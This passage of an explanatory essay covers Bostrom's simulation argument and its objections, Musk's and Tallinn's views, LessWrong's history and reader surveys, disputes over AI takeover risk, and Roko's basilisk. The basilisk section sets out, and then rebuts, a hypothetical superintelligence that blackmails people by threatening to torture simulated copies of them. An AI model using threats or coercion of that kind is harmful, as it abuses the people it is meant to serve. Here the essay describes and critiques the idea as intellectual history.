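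If one civilisation in 100 becomes posthuman, one in 100 of those runs ancestor-simulations, and each of those runs a million, the product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100. The fraction of people who are simulated, f_sim, is then 100/101, or about 99%. If only one civilisation in a million becomes posthuman, the product falls to 0.01 and f_sim to about 1%. But a planet-sized computer could run far more than a million simulations. With 10^15, the product is ten million even at the lower rate, and almost everyone is simulated. f_sim therefore stays small only if extremely few civilisations become posthuman or extremely few of those that do run ancestor-simulations.

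The last step turns this fraction into the probability that you are simulated. Under Bostrom's "bland indifference principle", if a fraction x of people with experiences like yours are simulated, and nothing tells you which group you belong to, you should believe with probability x that you are simulated. He compares this to carrying a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effects. If 30% of people carry it, you should think you have a 30% chance of carrying it until you take a test, however much you differ from everyone else.

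It follows that at least one of three things is true:

1. *Extinction:* almost no civilisation at our level ever becomes posthuman.
2. *Disinterest:* almost no posthuman civilisation runs ancestor-simulations.
3. *Simulation:* almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated, and so, almost certainly, are we.

The argument doesn't settle which of the three propositions is true, so a person can accept it and still doubt the simulation hypothesis. In 2003 Bostrom suggested dividing belief roughly evenly among them, which gives the simulation hypothesis a probability of about a third. He now says only that it has a "substantial probability". He notes that people often find one of the three obvious but disagree about which, and he thinks many of them are overconfident.

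### Objections and replies

The astronomer Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, calculates that the probability that we are simulated is below 50%. He combines extinction and disinterest into one hypothesis, that nobody makes such simulations, and gives it the same prior probability as the hypothesis that somebody does. If nobody does, the probability that we are simulated is zero. If somebody does and there are N simulated worlds besides the real one, it is N/(N + 1). Averaging the two cases gives ½ × N/(N + 1), which approaches 50% as N grows but never reaches it.

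The calculation is correct, but the 50% comes from the even odds at the start. Bostrom's three-way split gives a lower figure than Kipping's maximum, so Kipping's result counts against people who think we are almost certainly simulated, rather than against Bostrom. Bostrom and Kipping also agree that if we began running ancestor-simulations, that would be strong evidence against both extinction and disinterest, and we would have to conclude that we are almost certainly simulated too.

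Kipping also discusses an objection by the physicist Sean Carroll. If simulated civilisations run simulations of their own, most simulated people live at the lowest level, where too little computing power remains to simulate anyone. We should then expect to be unable to make such simulations, although the argument starts from the assumption that people can. Kipping replies that people at the lowest level could still make impressive simulations without conscious inhabitants, and could reasonably infer from them that better ones are possible.

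The original formula contained a mistake, which Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki corrected in 2011 in "A Patch for the Simulation Argument". The number of people per history cancels out only if civilisations that run simulations had about as many people in their early history as other civilisations did. Suppose the simulators' histories contain a billion people each, while the average history contains a billion billion. A hundred simulations for every real history would then add almost nothing to the total population, and nearly everyone would be real. One repair is to add the mild assumption that the difference in population is not astronomically large.

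The indifference principle is more controversial. In a 2003 reply to Bostrom, the philosopher Brian Weatherson set out four ways to read the principle and argued that none of them supports the conclusion. Bostrom's simplest defence is that if almost everyone is simulated and everyone bets on being simulated, almost everyone wins.

It is also unclear how to count minds. In *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019) imagine dividing a computer that runs a mind into two computers that each run the same mind on half the energy. If this doesn't double the number of observers, perhaps we should weight minds by the energy they use, so that an efficient simulation counts for less than a brain. They argue that simulated minds could still outweigh real ones if there were enough of them. Nobody knows the actual figures, but if each simulation used a millionth of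 a brain's energy and there were a billion simulations for every brain, the simulated minds would outweigh the real ones by a thousand to one.

The argument starts by assuming that computers can be conscious, so it fails if they can't. Turchin and colleagues add that even if they can, simulating consciousness might take a lot of computing power and be useless to the simulators, who would then fill most of their worlds with people who feel nothing. In that case, your own experience would be evidence that you aren't simulated.

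Chalmers, the philosopher who restated Good's intelligence explosion, has a well-known argument that computers can be conscious. In his thought experiment, a surgeon replaces your neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. If chips can't support experience, yours must fade or vanish along the way, while you go on saying that nothing has changed. Chalmers finds it more plausible that your experience would survive. In *Reality+* (2022) he puts the chance that we are simulated at 25% or more. He also argues that a simulated world would be real, with tables and trees made of digital processes.

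In a 2025 paper, the astrophysicist Franco Vazza calculated the energy needed to simulate the visible universe, the Earth alone, and the Earth at low resolution, and found that all three were out of reach for a universe with physics like ours. Bostrom answers that critics who assume a comprehensive simulation miss the point, because simulators could fake what people observe, including the readings of their instruments. This only partly answers Vazza, who did consider a low-resolution Earth, but his calculation doesn't cover a superintelligence that invents plausible details as people look for them.

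This reply makes the hypothesis very hard to test. Bostrom accepts that no simple experiment would settle the question, but he says evidence about the other two options is still relevant. For example, if we came close to technological maturity without meeting any great danger, extinction would look less likely and simulation more likely.

### Simulation shutdown and badly programmed superintelligence

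Bostrom (2002) covers both the simulation hypothesis and dangerous AI in *Existential Risks*, a survey of threats to humanity. He divides existential disasters into "bangs" (sudden extinction), "crunches" (people survive but never become posthuman), "shrieks" (a posthuman future that realises very little of what was possible and desirable) and "whimpers" (a slow loss of everything we value). He ranks the bangs roughly from most to least probable, and the first four are deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, the shutdown of our simulation and badly programmed superintelligence.

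He knew that readers might find simulation shutdown frivolous next to nuclear war, but he thought it would be "intellectually dishonest" to omit it unless someone refuted the argument. The list shows that he was worrying about both dangers at the same time. Since it also includes asteroids, in tenth place, a shared place on the list doesn't show that either worry depends on the other.

Later in the paper Bostrom does connect the simulation argument to extinction, calling its conclusion "pessimistic" and including it among the indirect evidence on humanity's prospects. After weighing the evidence, he writes that it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25%. He reasons that most people don't believe they are simulated, so they have to put more weight on extinction or disinterest.

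Whether the argument should make someone expect extinction depends on how they respond to it. Someone might assign 30% to extinction, 10% to disinterest in running ancestor-simulations, and 60% to a future in which we, the originals, run countless such simulations. The argument rules out that future. If she moves all of that 60% to the simulation hypothesis, as the indifference principle recommends, her estimate for extinction stays at 30%. It rises to 75% only if she rejects that hypothesis and divides the 60% between extinction and disinterest in proportion to their original probabilities. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom writes that we may hope we are simulated, since that would make extinction less likely.

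The extinction option covers every way civilisations might fail to become posthuman, including war, collapse and permanent stagnation, and Bostrom's own example is nanotechnology, not AI. AI doom is an awkward fit because an AI that killed its makers would still have their computers, and it might simulate their history to study how they behaved or to predict what similar beings elsewhere would do. Those simulations would contain people like us no matter who ran them. Turchin and colleagues point out that aliens could simulate us too, so the end of humanity wouldn't prevent simulations of it. Someone could therefore be certain that AI will kill everyone and also think that we are probably simulated.

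The AI warning doesn't need the simulation argument either, because it requires a capable machine and not a conscious one.

A simulated civilisation that built a superintelligence might use so much computing power that its simulators would switch off the simulation. Bostrom mentions this possibility in his 2003 paper, and Turchin and colleagues expect most simulations to end once they have modelled the singularity. This would be a reason to fear even a perfectly obedient superintelligence, but it is not part of the four-step argument.

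The simulation argument and the AI warning both assume that a computer can match the intelligence of a brain. Both grew out of forecasts of enormous computing power, many of them by writers the Extropians read, such as Moravec and the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler. But the simulation argument requires computers roughly the size of planets, while the AI warning requires only a machine that can outmanoeuvre people.

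Bostrom also applied reasoning about observers to human extinction in general. He discusses two arguments, neither of which identifies what would kill us. The Doomsday argument treats you as a random draw from all the people who will ever live. If trillions of people were still to come, you would be surprisingly early, so perhaps there won't be trillions. Bostrom thinks it is a mistake to apply this to our situation. He takes more seriously an argument based on the absence of any signs of alien civilisations. It concludes that some step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation spread across the stars must be extremely improbable, and that this step may still be ahead of us.

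### Creators and afterlives

Bostrom himself noted the likeness to religion in the 2003 paper, writing that the simulators would in some ways be like gods to us. They would have created our world, would be far more intelligent than we are, and could watch everything in it and break its physical laws. They might themselves be simulated by more powerful beings. Since nobody could be sure they weren't simulated, everyone would have a reason to behave well in case their simulators were judging them.

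In a newspaper article, Bostrom (2003), in *The Simulation Argument*, explains how an afterlife could work. The simulators could continue a dead person in another simulation, or give her an artificial body in their own world. If they happened to share the faith of today's Christian fundamentalists, they might reward and punish people by Christian standards. (Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from LessWrong, features a future AI that hands out such punishments.)

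Others have taken the comparison further. In October 2025, Harvard's Center for the Study of World Religions interviewed Rizwan Virk, a video-game entrepreneur who writes about simulation theory, for *Pop Apocalypse*, about subjects including reincarnation and angels. Some philosophers of religion use the hypothesis to explain why a good God would permit earthquakes and disease. They argue that if simulators freely chose to put these things in our world, God is no more to blame for them than for human crimes.

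Bostrom says in his FAQ that one lifelong atheist became an agnostic immediately after hearing the argument. He also says it somewhat widened his own "spiritual aperture". But he stresses that simulators would be natural beings subject to the laws of their own world, and that the hypothesis neither implies nor rules out God's existence. He advises readers to brush their teeth, sleep enough and be kind to people and animals.

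The simulation hypothesis resembles belief in a creator and an afterlife, so critics who think transhumanists have rebuilt religion out of technology can fairly cite it. But the warning about AI doesn't include a creator or an afterlife.

### Musk and Tallinn

Elon Musk has done more than anyone except Bostrom to make the idea famous. At a technology conference in June 2016, he compared *Pong*, the 1970s game of two rectangles and a dot, with the realistic games that millions now play together, The Washington Times (2016) reported. He reasoned that if games keep improving, they will become indistinguishable from reality and run on billions of machines. He concluded that the odds that we are in "base reality" are "one in billions", as quoted by Snopes (2017). At the same event, he warned that we might become pets of superintelligent AI and said we should find ways to merge with technology,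 according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk*.

Musk also said that we should hope we are simulated, because the alternative is that "civilization will cease to exist". This leaves out the possibility that advanced civilisations have no interest in running simulations, which he would have to rule out for his odds to follow. His remark also shows that his two beliefs are in tension, since he sees the simulation as a reason to think that civilisations survive. *We're Probably Living in a Simulation, Elon Musk Says* quotes him repeating the reasoning to the podcaster Joe Rogan in 2018, when he said that "we are most likely in a simulation, because we exist".

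IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Brands Sam Altman 'So Deceptive'* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Musk had lowered his estimate of the probability that we live in a simulation to 50%. According to the Serbian news summary *Mask* (2026), he had asked a physicist, who said 0%, and a computer scientist, who said 100%, and took the middle. The figure happens to match Kipping's upper limit, but averaging two people's answers is a weak argument for it. In the same podcast, Musk proposed that rival AI companies check each other's models before release.

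Musk discussed simulation, a creator and AI safety together in an interview for Tablet magazine's podcast on 1 December 2026, which Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) translated into Chinese. He said that some creator may well have made us in its image, much as Tesla gives its robots a human shape, and that dark matter might be a bug in the program. He also expects some people to worship a superintelligence. But the reason he gave for fearing AI doesn't depend on whether the world is simulated. He recalled telling Google's co-founder Larry Page that humans must survive alongside machines, and Page calling him a "speciesist". Musk concluded that the man in charge of most of the world's AI talent didn't care whether humanity lasted, and he helped found OpenAI as a counterweight.

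Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to the Singularity Institute, connected the two ideas more deliberately. His talk *Why Now?* (Tallinn, 2012), given at the institute's 2012 Singularity Summit, follows a cartoon programmer named Fred, who learns that an intelligence explosion may soon turn the whole universe into computing material. Some versions of this are wonderful for humans, but "in others we die". Fred then wonders why he is alive at the most important moment since the Big Bang. Tallinn compares this to winning a lottery at odds of 1 in 10^60, which should make you suspect that you have misunderstood the rules.

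Tallinn answers that such moments may be common. Superintelligences in distant parts of the universe, or in other universes, might be unable to reach one another, so they could look for company by simulating the many ways in which a superintelligence might arise. Starting from the beginning each time would be wasteful, so they would rewind a little and try a different ending. They would therefore simulate the years just before a singularity far more often than any others. If so, Fred should expect to find himself in those years. Tallinn considered the extinction option "unlikely, not to mention overly pessimistic". He inferred the simulation from the expectation of superintelligence, so a listener who rejects his conclusion has no reason to give up that expectation.

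Tallinn also insisted that believing in a simulation is no excuse for treating the world as unreal. He passed on a remark by Michael Vassar, a former president of the institute, that if you think you are Napoleon, you should act as Napoleon would, even though you know that most people who think so are in mental institutions, because if you are right your actions matter a great deal. Tallinn thought some copies of us do live in the real universe, where their actions have "real and unsupervised cosmic consequences".

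## LessWrong: a forum for better reasoning that recruited for AI safety

Tallinn, like many of today's doomers, discovered the AI argument by reading Yudkowsky online. Yudkowsky did much of his writing on *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog that Hanson opened in November 2006 with support from Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Hanson wrote mostly about hidden motives, while Yudkowsky wrote about how to think, publishing nearly a post a day for about two years. In early 2009 he moved these posts to LessWrong, a new site where anyone could contribute and readers voted on posts. People call his posts "the Sequences" because he arranged them in series, with each post building on earlier ones.

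Yudkowsky had spent years trying to explain the danger of AI, but he kept having to answer more basic objections first, such as that a clever machine would surely be kind, or that nobody can put a probability on something that has never happened. He concluded that people could not judge the argument until they reasoned better. His own case supported this, since he had been clever and still badly wrong about AI for six years, a mistake he describes in the Sequences.

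He was open about hoping to gain supporters. In 2009 he wrote that many causes would benefit if more people were rational, and that his own was one of them. But he also asked users not to mention AI or the singularity for the site's first couple of months, so that these subjects wouldn't dominate it.

### What the Sequences teach

The teaching centers on Bayes' theorem, a rule for how far new evidence should shift a belief. Yudkowsky's standard example is a screening test for breast cancer. In it, 1% of the women screened have cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer and 80 of those test positive, but so do about 950 of the other 9,900. A woman who tests positive therefore has an 80 in 1,030 chance of having cancer, or about 7.8%. Most people, including most doctors, guess far higher because they forget how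 rare the disease is.

Readers learn to treat all their beliefs as probabilities that change with the evidence. Someone used to this finds it natural to have a p(doom). However, Bayes' theorem doesn't supply the starting probability, so two people can both apply it perfectly and end up at 5% and 95%.

The Sequences also cover cognitive biases, which are predictable errors in human judgement. In one experiment Yudkowsky cites, researchers asked people what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Yudkowsky argued in a 2008 book chapter that people similarly misjudge human extinction, because they can't feel how much worse it is than an ordinary disaster and can't remember an example of it.

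Other posts are about minds unlike ours. Yudkowsky describes old science-fiction magazine covers on which a monster carries off a woman in a torn dress, and asks why a creature from another planet would find her attractive. The artist found her attractive and mistook his own reaction for a property of the woman that any mind would notice. Yudkowsky had made much the same mistake when he expected every superintelligence to discover what is right.

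"The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007) describes a device that brings about whatever outcome you specify. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you ask for her to be far from it. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. You could add that she must be alive, but then she might survive with terrible injuries, and however many conditions you add, you will probably leave out something else you care about. Wiener had made a similar point with the monkey's paw. Readers who reach Yudkowsky's case about AI have already met its second and fourth steps, that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals and that nobody knows how to specify them.

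He also taught readers to accept strange conclusions if the reasoning seemed sound. He argued that it is worse for an unimaginably large number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye than for one person to be tortured for fifty years, because enough tiny harms add up to more than any single large one. Many of his readers disagreed. In a series on quantum mechanics, he argued that the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, is clearly correct, and that physicists would see this if they were better trained in reasoning. This was useful preparation for the AI argument, which few AI researchers took seriously in 2008. It also invited overconfidence, since an amateur who thinks he has caught a whole profession in an error is usually wrong.

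One lesson in the Sequences, that adding details to a story makes it more vivid but less probable, counts against the AI argument. If each of the argument's four steps has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. Yudkowsky has since replied that people who multiply like this tend to set the later numbers too low, because they don't properly imagine the earlier steps having come true. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump even odds at each of six hurdles, and so a 2% chance of the Republican nomination. This is a fair warning about method, but it gives no reason to think the AI steps are highly probable.

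### Harry Potter and the workshops

In 2010 Yudkowsky began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a free online novel, under the pen name "Less Wrong". In his version, Harry's aunt has married an Oxford professor, and Harry arrives at wizard school with a scientific education and starts running experiments on magic. Yudkowsky finished the novel in 2015, at more than 600,000 words. It is full of transhumanism, though it isn't about AI. Harry considers death an enemy that people should defeat, and he is appalled that wizards accept it.

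The novel brought many readers to LessWrong. In 2011, 18% of respondents to the site's survey had found it through the novel. In 2022 the figure was 29%, more than for any other source. In 2024, almost a decade after the last chapter came out, it was still 22%, and 8 of the 42 respondents who had joined within the past year had come through the novel.

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) reached far fewer people, but taught them in workshops that lasted about four days. It grew out of the Singularity Institute and opened in Berkeley in 2012, with Anna Salamon and Julia Galef among its founders. The founders thought that reading about biases does little to correct them, so the workshops taught mental habits. In "goal factoring", for example, you list everything you hope to get from an activity and look for a better way to get each thing.

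CFAR was founded to teach such skills to people with all sorts of aims, though its founders hoped some would go on to work on existential risk. It also ran programmes with MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute) to find mathematicians and programmers who might do AI safety research. At the end of 2016, Salamon announced that CFAR would focus on AI safety, and some supporters who had valued its neutrality between causes objected. Of the 269 people who answered a question about CFAR workshops in LessWrong's 2024 survey, only 18 had attended a full one.

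### What readers believe

Volunteers have surveyed LessWrong's readers in most years since 2009. Scott Alexander, then known on the site as Yvain, ran the early surveys and published the first as *Survey Results*. The number of respondents peaked at 3,083 in 2016, when the organiser also sought out people who had left for related blogs, and has since been much lower. The three columns of probabilities below give the median answer. "God" means a supernatural creator of the universe, and "cryonics works" means that an average person frozen today will return to life.

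| Year | Respondents | God exists | We live in a simulation | Cryonics works | Signed up for cryonics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | 0% | 5% | 10% | 3 people (2%) |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 0% | 5% | 10% | 47 people (4.3%) |
| 2022 | 186 | 1% | 11% | 10% | 5 people (2.9%) |
| 2023 | 558 | 1% | 10% | 10% | 24 people (4.6%) |
| 2024 | 279 | 1% | 15% | 10% | 13 people (5.0%) |

The typical respondent is close to certain that there is no God and thinks that we probably don't live in a simulation. But a minority take the simulation hypothesis very seriously. In 2011 a quarter of respondents gave it a probability of at least 33%, about as high as in Bostrom's three-way split, and in 2024 a quarter gave it at least 40%. Respondents consistently rate a simulated world more likely than a supernatural creator, so they seem to distinguish simulators from gods, as Bostrom does.

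Belief in cryonics has hardly changed. In 2014 the most common estimate of the probability that it works was again 10%, according to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Average Probability of Cryonics Working in LessWrong Survey*. The sign-up rate is small but unusually high, given that cryonics companies have only a few thousand customers worldwide. The Brain Preservation Foundation also reports that in 2016, 252 of 1,766 people (14%) named this side of LessWrong as a major frustration.

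The people who sign up for cryonics aren't always the ones most confident that it will work. *LessWrong and cryonics* reports that a sixth of long-standing members in the 2012 survey had signed up, though long-standing members as a group thought cryonics less likely to work than newcomers did. *Cryonics p(success) estimates are only weakly associated with interest in pursuing cryonics* gives median estimates of the chance of success for 2023: 17.5% among people who had signed up, 30% among those who wanted to but kept putting it off, 10% among those still considering it and 5% among the uninterested. Someone can therefore sign up while expecting cryonics to fail, as you would predict of people who had learned to multiply small probabilities by large rewards.

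There is no good figure for how many respondents call themselves transhumanists. *2022 Survey Results* reports that one person wrote in "Transhumanism" as a community they belonged to, but it wasn't a listed option, and people often skip write-in questions. A better guide is the probability respondents give that someone now alive will live to 1,000. The median was 20% in 2009, 10% in 2011 and 25% in both 2022 and 2024. Most people outside the community would surely give a much lower figure.

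Fear of AI was less common than one might expect from the site's origins. In 2011, Alexander asked respondents which catastrophe worried them most. *2011 Survey Results* puts an engineered pandemic first with 17.8% and unfriendly AI second with 16.5%, ahead of nuclear war with 13.9%. Yet 38.5% of respondents had read at least three quarters of Yudkowsky's Sequences, so many of those readers feared something else more than AI. The 2022 results don't include this question. In 2024, 24% considered themselves members of the AI alignment community, 29% "sorta" did and 47% did not. The figures for effective altruism were similar, with 26% considering themselves members and 43% not.

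Respondents have become more worried about the future in general. Their median estimate of the chance that a catastrophe will kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100 was 20% in 2009 and 2011, and 30% in 2024. The question's wording in 2022 and 2023 was confusing enough that some people may have answered the wrong way round. The median predicted date for the singularity moved from 2067 in the first survey to 2080 in the second, and then to about 2040 in the most recent surveys.

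### Do believers in one idea believe in all of them?

If the ideas came as a package, the most committed members should believe every part of it more strongly than casual readers do. In a comment below the results, a LessWrong user tested this on 822 responses from the 2011 survey. The user scored each person's attachment to the site by how long they had been there, how much of the Sequences they had read, and their karma, the points earned from other people's votes.

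Members more attached to LessWrong were more likely to fear AI above other catastrophes, expected the singularity sooner, and gave higher odds to the many-worlds interpretation. They gave lower odds to cryonics, though they were more likely to have signed up for it or to be considering it. They gave slightly higher odds to the simulation hypothesis, but the difference could have been due to chance. The user couldn't tell whether reading Yudkowsky changes people's minds or people who already agree with him stay longer.

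Some beliefs cluster. In 2009, people who rated cryonics highly also tended to expect drugs that would extend life past the age of 1,000. In that smaller sample, the heaviest readers were more confident in cryonics. Alexander warned that he had checked a couple of hundred correlations, enough for several to appear by chance.

People choose whether to take these surveys, and enthusiasts answer more often than occasional visitors. In 2024, 27% of respondents had written a post that reached the front page, which can't be true of readers in general. The respondents also change from year to year, so a rising median may mean that people changed their minds or that different people answered. A few answers are jokes. In 2023, two people said they were practically certain that Barack Obama was secretly a hippopotamus. In 2022, 10% called LessWrong a cult and 27% said "maybe", but the question may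 not have been serious, since the same survey asked whether a stranger in a hooded robe had ever offered them the secrets of the universe.

Over-representing enthusiasts should make these ideas look more popular than they are, yet the typical respondent doubts most of them. That is good evidence against the claim that anyone who accepts one of the ideas accepts them all. The surveys fit well with a weaker claim, that LessWrong readers are far more open than the public to cryonics, extreme longevity and simulated worlds, and that people who take one unusual idea seriously will probably consider the next.

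### Dissent

The community's best-known disagreement about AI, the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky about "foom," predates LessWrong. It took place on *Overcoming Bias*, whose readers would soon move to the new site.

Hanson estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting and gathering, about every thousand years once they farmed, and about every fifteen years since industrialization. He thought a similar jump could make the economy double in weeks, and that machine intelligence was the most likely cause. But he expected the whole world economy to speed up together, whereas Yudkowsky thought a single project could pull far ahead.

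They also disagreed about what intelligence is. Hanson thought a mind's power comes mostly from a huge stock of useful knowledge and small tricks, which take a long time to gather, so he was sympathetic to Cyc, a project whose staff typed common-sense facts into a computer by hand. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights about how minds work would matter more. He pointed out that human brains are not very different from those of chimpanzees, yet only humans have been to the Moon.

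A dispute about method lay behind this. Hanson wanted to rely on ideas that researchers had already tested against data, such as economists' models of innovation, and distrusted new abstractions made up for the occasion. Yudkowsky replied that those models take the human brain as fixed.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson has been clearly vindicated. Systems that learn by general methods have far outperformed Cyc, which supports Yudkowsky's view. But they needed vast amounts of data and computing power, and several companies built similar ones at about the same time, which is much closer to what Hanson expected. Even on LessWrong, which Yudkowsky had founded, 29 of the 114 people with an opinion in the 2009 survey preferred Hanson's version of the singularity, while 85 preferred Yudkowsky's.

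Later critics accepted more of Yudkowsky's premises but still reached much lower estimates of the risk. In 2022 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training chatbots on human feedback, posted a long list on LessWrong of his agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky. He thought Yudkowsky stated many good points with far more confidence than his arguments justified. Christiano expected researchers to encounter the same problems in weaker systems first and learn from them before a mistake could kill everyone. The following year he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%.

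Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, argued in 2022 that the reasoning behind fears of AI catastrophe also seems to apply to large companies. They are more capable than any individual and pursue goals that don't match human values very well, but they haven't destroyed humanity. One answer is that companies consist of people, who think at human speed and can refuse to cooperate. This weakens the comparison, but it also means the danger from AI depends on how far machines can operate without people.

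In 2023 Quintin Pope criticised one of Yudkowsky's favourite analogies, which compares AI training to evolution. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, yet humans invented contraception, and Yudkowsky concludes that training a mind towards a goal doesn't make it want that goal. Pope objected that evolution could only alter genes, after which each brain had to learn for itself, whereas developers adjust the network directly, thousands of times, according to how it behaves. This distinction is real, but it doesn't show that developers reward the behaviour they want. In an essay later that year, Pope and Nora Belrose put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%.

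Professionals who know these arguments well also disagree. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* reports a 2021 survey that asked people working on long-term risks from AI how likely it is that too little technical safety research will make the future drastically worse than it could have been. The median answer was 20%. According to a comment on *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*, staff of MIRI, Yudkowsky's own institute, averaged 70%, and everyone else averaged about 19%. The 70% is a rough figure because only five respondents said they worked at MIRI. Most of the other respondents were much less pessimistic, though they included people from OpenAI, Berkeley and Bostrom's institute at Oxford who knew the same arguments and often the same people.

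## Roko's basilisk: a thought experiment that critics compare to hell

On 23 July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted an argument that a future AI might torture people for not having helped to build it. He meant it as an objection to Yudkowsky's plans. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject, which made the argument famous. It is named after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because just hearing the argument supposedly put you in danger. Critics often cite it as evidence that rationalists have reinvented hell.

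### The argument

Yudkowsky hoped that someone would build a superintelligence to pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Roko argued that even this machine could resort to blackmail.

1. A benevolent superintelligence would prevent a vast amount of suffering and death, so it would want to have existed sooner.
2. People in the past could have hastened its arrival by giving money. The AI may therefore have committed itself to punishing anyone who knew about existential risks and gave less than all of their disposable income to reducing them.
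3. Many of those people would be dead by then. But the AI could use surviving data to make simulated copies of them, as Singler (2016), in *Don’t read this post*, explains, and punish the copies.
4. People who foresee this will give more, so the threat works before the AI exists.
5. The threat can influence only people who have thought about it, so they are the AI's main targets.

Roko conceded that the punishment would be unjust, but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian".

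In the version of the third step told in Freethought Blogs' *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), the AI threatens to clone you and torture the clone. You have a selfish reason to fear this if you think an exact copy of you would be you, as many people who hope to upload their minds do. You also have one if you suspect that you are already the copy, a possibility familiar from Bostrom's simulation argument.

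The fourth step is stranger, because a punishment in the future can't cause a donation today. Roko relied on a theory of Yudkowsky's about how to make decisions, which LessWrong's *Roko’s basilisk* explains using the prisoner's dilemma. You and another player each choose to cooperate or defect. If you both cooperate, you get $10 each, and if you both defect, you get $1 each. If only one of you defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, you earn more by defecting ($15 instead of $10, or $1 instead of nothing). So under causal decision theory, the standard view, you should defect.

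Now suppose that the other player is an exact copy of you. Your choice doesn't cause the copy's choice, but the two always match, so the only possible results are $10 each and $1 each, and cooperating is better. Yudkowsky's *timeless decision theory* gives this answer. Under this theory, you choose as if you were deciding what your way of reasoning will produce wherever it occurs, including in a copy of you or in someone else's accurate prediction of you.

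They would match even if the copy lived in another century. In LessWrong's example, Alice lives now and has the complete program of Bob, an AI that someone will build later. Bob's program makes him do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. Alice reads the program, sees that Bob will carry out his threat, and pays. If Bob followed causal decision theory, he would reason that punishing Alice can't change whether she left the money. Alice would see that in the program and keep her money. Roko put the people of 2010 in Alice's place and a superintelligence in Bob's.

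Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI that reasons like this about humanity's extrapolated wishes. When a commenter objected that threats of torture would bring the Singularity Institute a mob with pitchforks instead of donations, Roko replied that he sided with the mob.

### Why the threat fails

Once the AI exists, torturing you for not helping would use up computing power and wouldn't make the AI arrive any sooner, so it has no reason to do it. Most people think of this objection first, and it is enough under causal decision theory. It doesn't settle the matter for an AI that follows timeless decision theory. Such an AI can use resources to keep a promise after the other side has done its part, so perhaps it could also use them to carry out a threat. Yudkowsky accepted this in a 2014 discussion on Reddit and relied mainly on a different objection.

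Alice gives in because she has read Bob's program and knows that he isn't bluffing. You can't read the program of a superintelligence that may exist in fifty years, so your beliefs about it would be the same whether or not it eventually tortured anyone. The AI would therefore do best if you believed its threat but it never followed through. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail even if they were trying to.

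People can also remove the reason for the threat by refusing to give in. An AI that can predict you well enough to blackmail you can also predict that you will ignore it, in which case torturing you would use resources and gain it nothing. Yudkowsky has illustrated the principle with a game about dividing $10, though he wasn't discussing the basilisk at the time. You think $5 each is fair, but the other player demands $6, and if you refuse, you both get nothing. If you accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, the other player will get slightly less than $5 on average (5/6 × $6), and so gains nothing by demanding more than $5. With pure blackmail, the fair amount to hand over is zero, so you should never give in.

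This reply protects only people who can stick to the policy, and frightened people do pay ransoms. LessWrong acknowledges that nobody has proved mathematically which decision theories are safe from blackmail. But Roko's argument depends on the threat working, and nobody has proved that it would.

A third objection is that other imaginable AIs would punish the opposite behaviour. The web comic *xkcd* joked about one in 2014. The speaker in the comic's hidden caption, which explain xkcd's *1450* reproduces, is trying to create a superintelligence that forever tortures anyone who didn't mock people worried about the basilisk. A more serious example is an AI that punishes people for rushing to build it before anyone knew how to make it safe.

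### The comparison with Pascal's wager

The same objection applies to Pascal's wager, the 17th-century argument that you should believe in God because you lose little if you are wrong and escape hell if you are right. The Last Word on Nothing's *Redux* works through the wager case by case and discusses whether the basilisk is the same argument for technologists. The table compares the two arguments, with a column for a rival that makes the opposite demand.

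| Your choice | The God or AI exists | Neither exists | A rival with the opposite demand exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe in God | Heaven | Small cost of a religious life | Hell |
| Don't believe | Hell | No loss | Heaven |
| Help build the AI | Spared, but poorer | Poorer | Torture |
| Don't help | Torture | No loss | Spared |

Helping is worthwhile only if (*p* − *q*) × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the probability of an AI that punishes people who didn't help, *q* is the probability of one that punishes people who did, *L* is how bad the torture is, and *c* is the sacrifice that helping requires. If the torture is a billion times worse than the sacrifice, and you consider only Roko's AI, a one-in-a-million chance is enough to justify helping, since the expected harm (0.000001 × 1,000,000,000) is 1,000 times the sacrifice. But if an AI that punishes helpers is just as likely,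 *p* − *q* is zero and helping isn't worthwhile, however terrible the torture is.

This is the weakest of the three objections, because the two probabilities may not be equal. It is easier to see why an AI would want to have existed sooner than why it would want people to mock a blog post. If you think *p* is even slightly greater than *q*, a large enough *L* restores the wager. The better reply is that wanting to have existed sooner doesn't give the AI a reason to torture anyone afterwards.

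The two wagers also differ in ways the table doesn't show. Whether Pascal's God exists doesn't depend on what people believe, but people would face the basilisk only if someone built it. Those who help build it would also get no reward reserved for them, since a benevolent AI would presumably look after everyone else too.

### The post, the ban and the explanation

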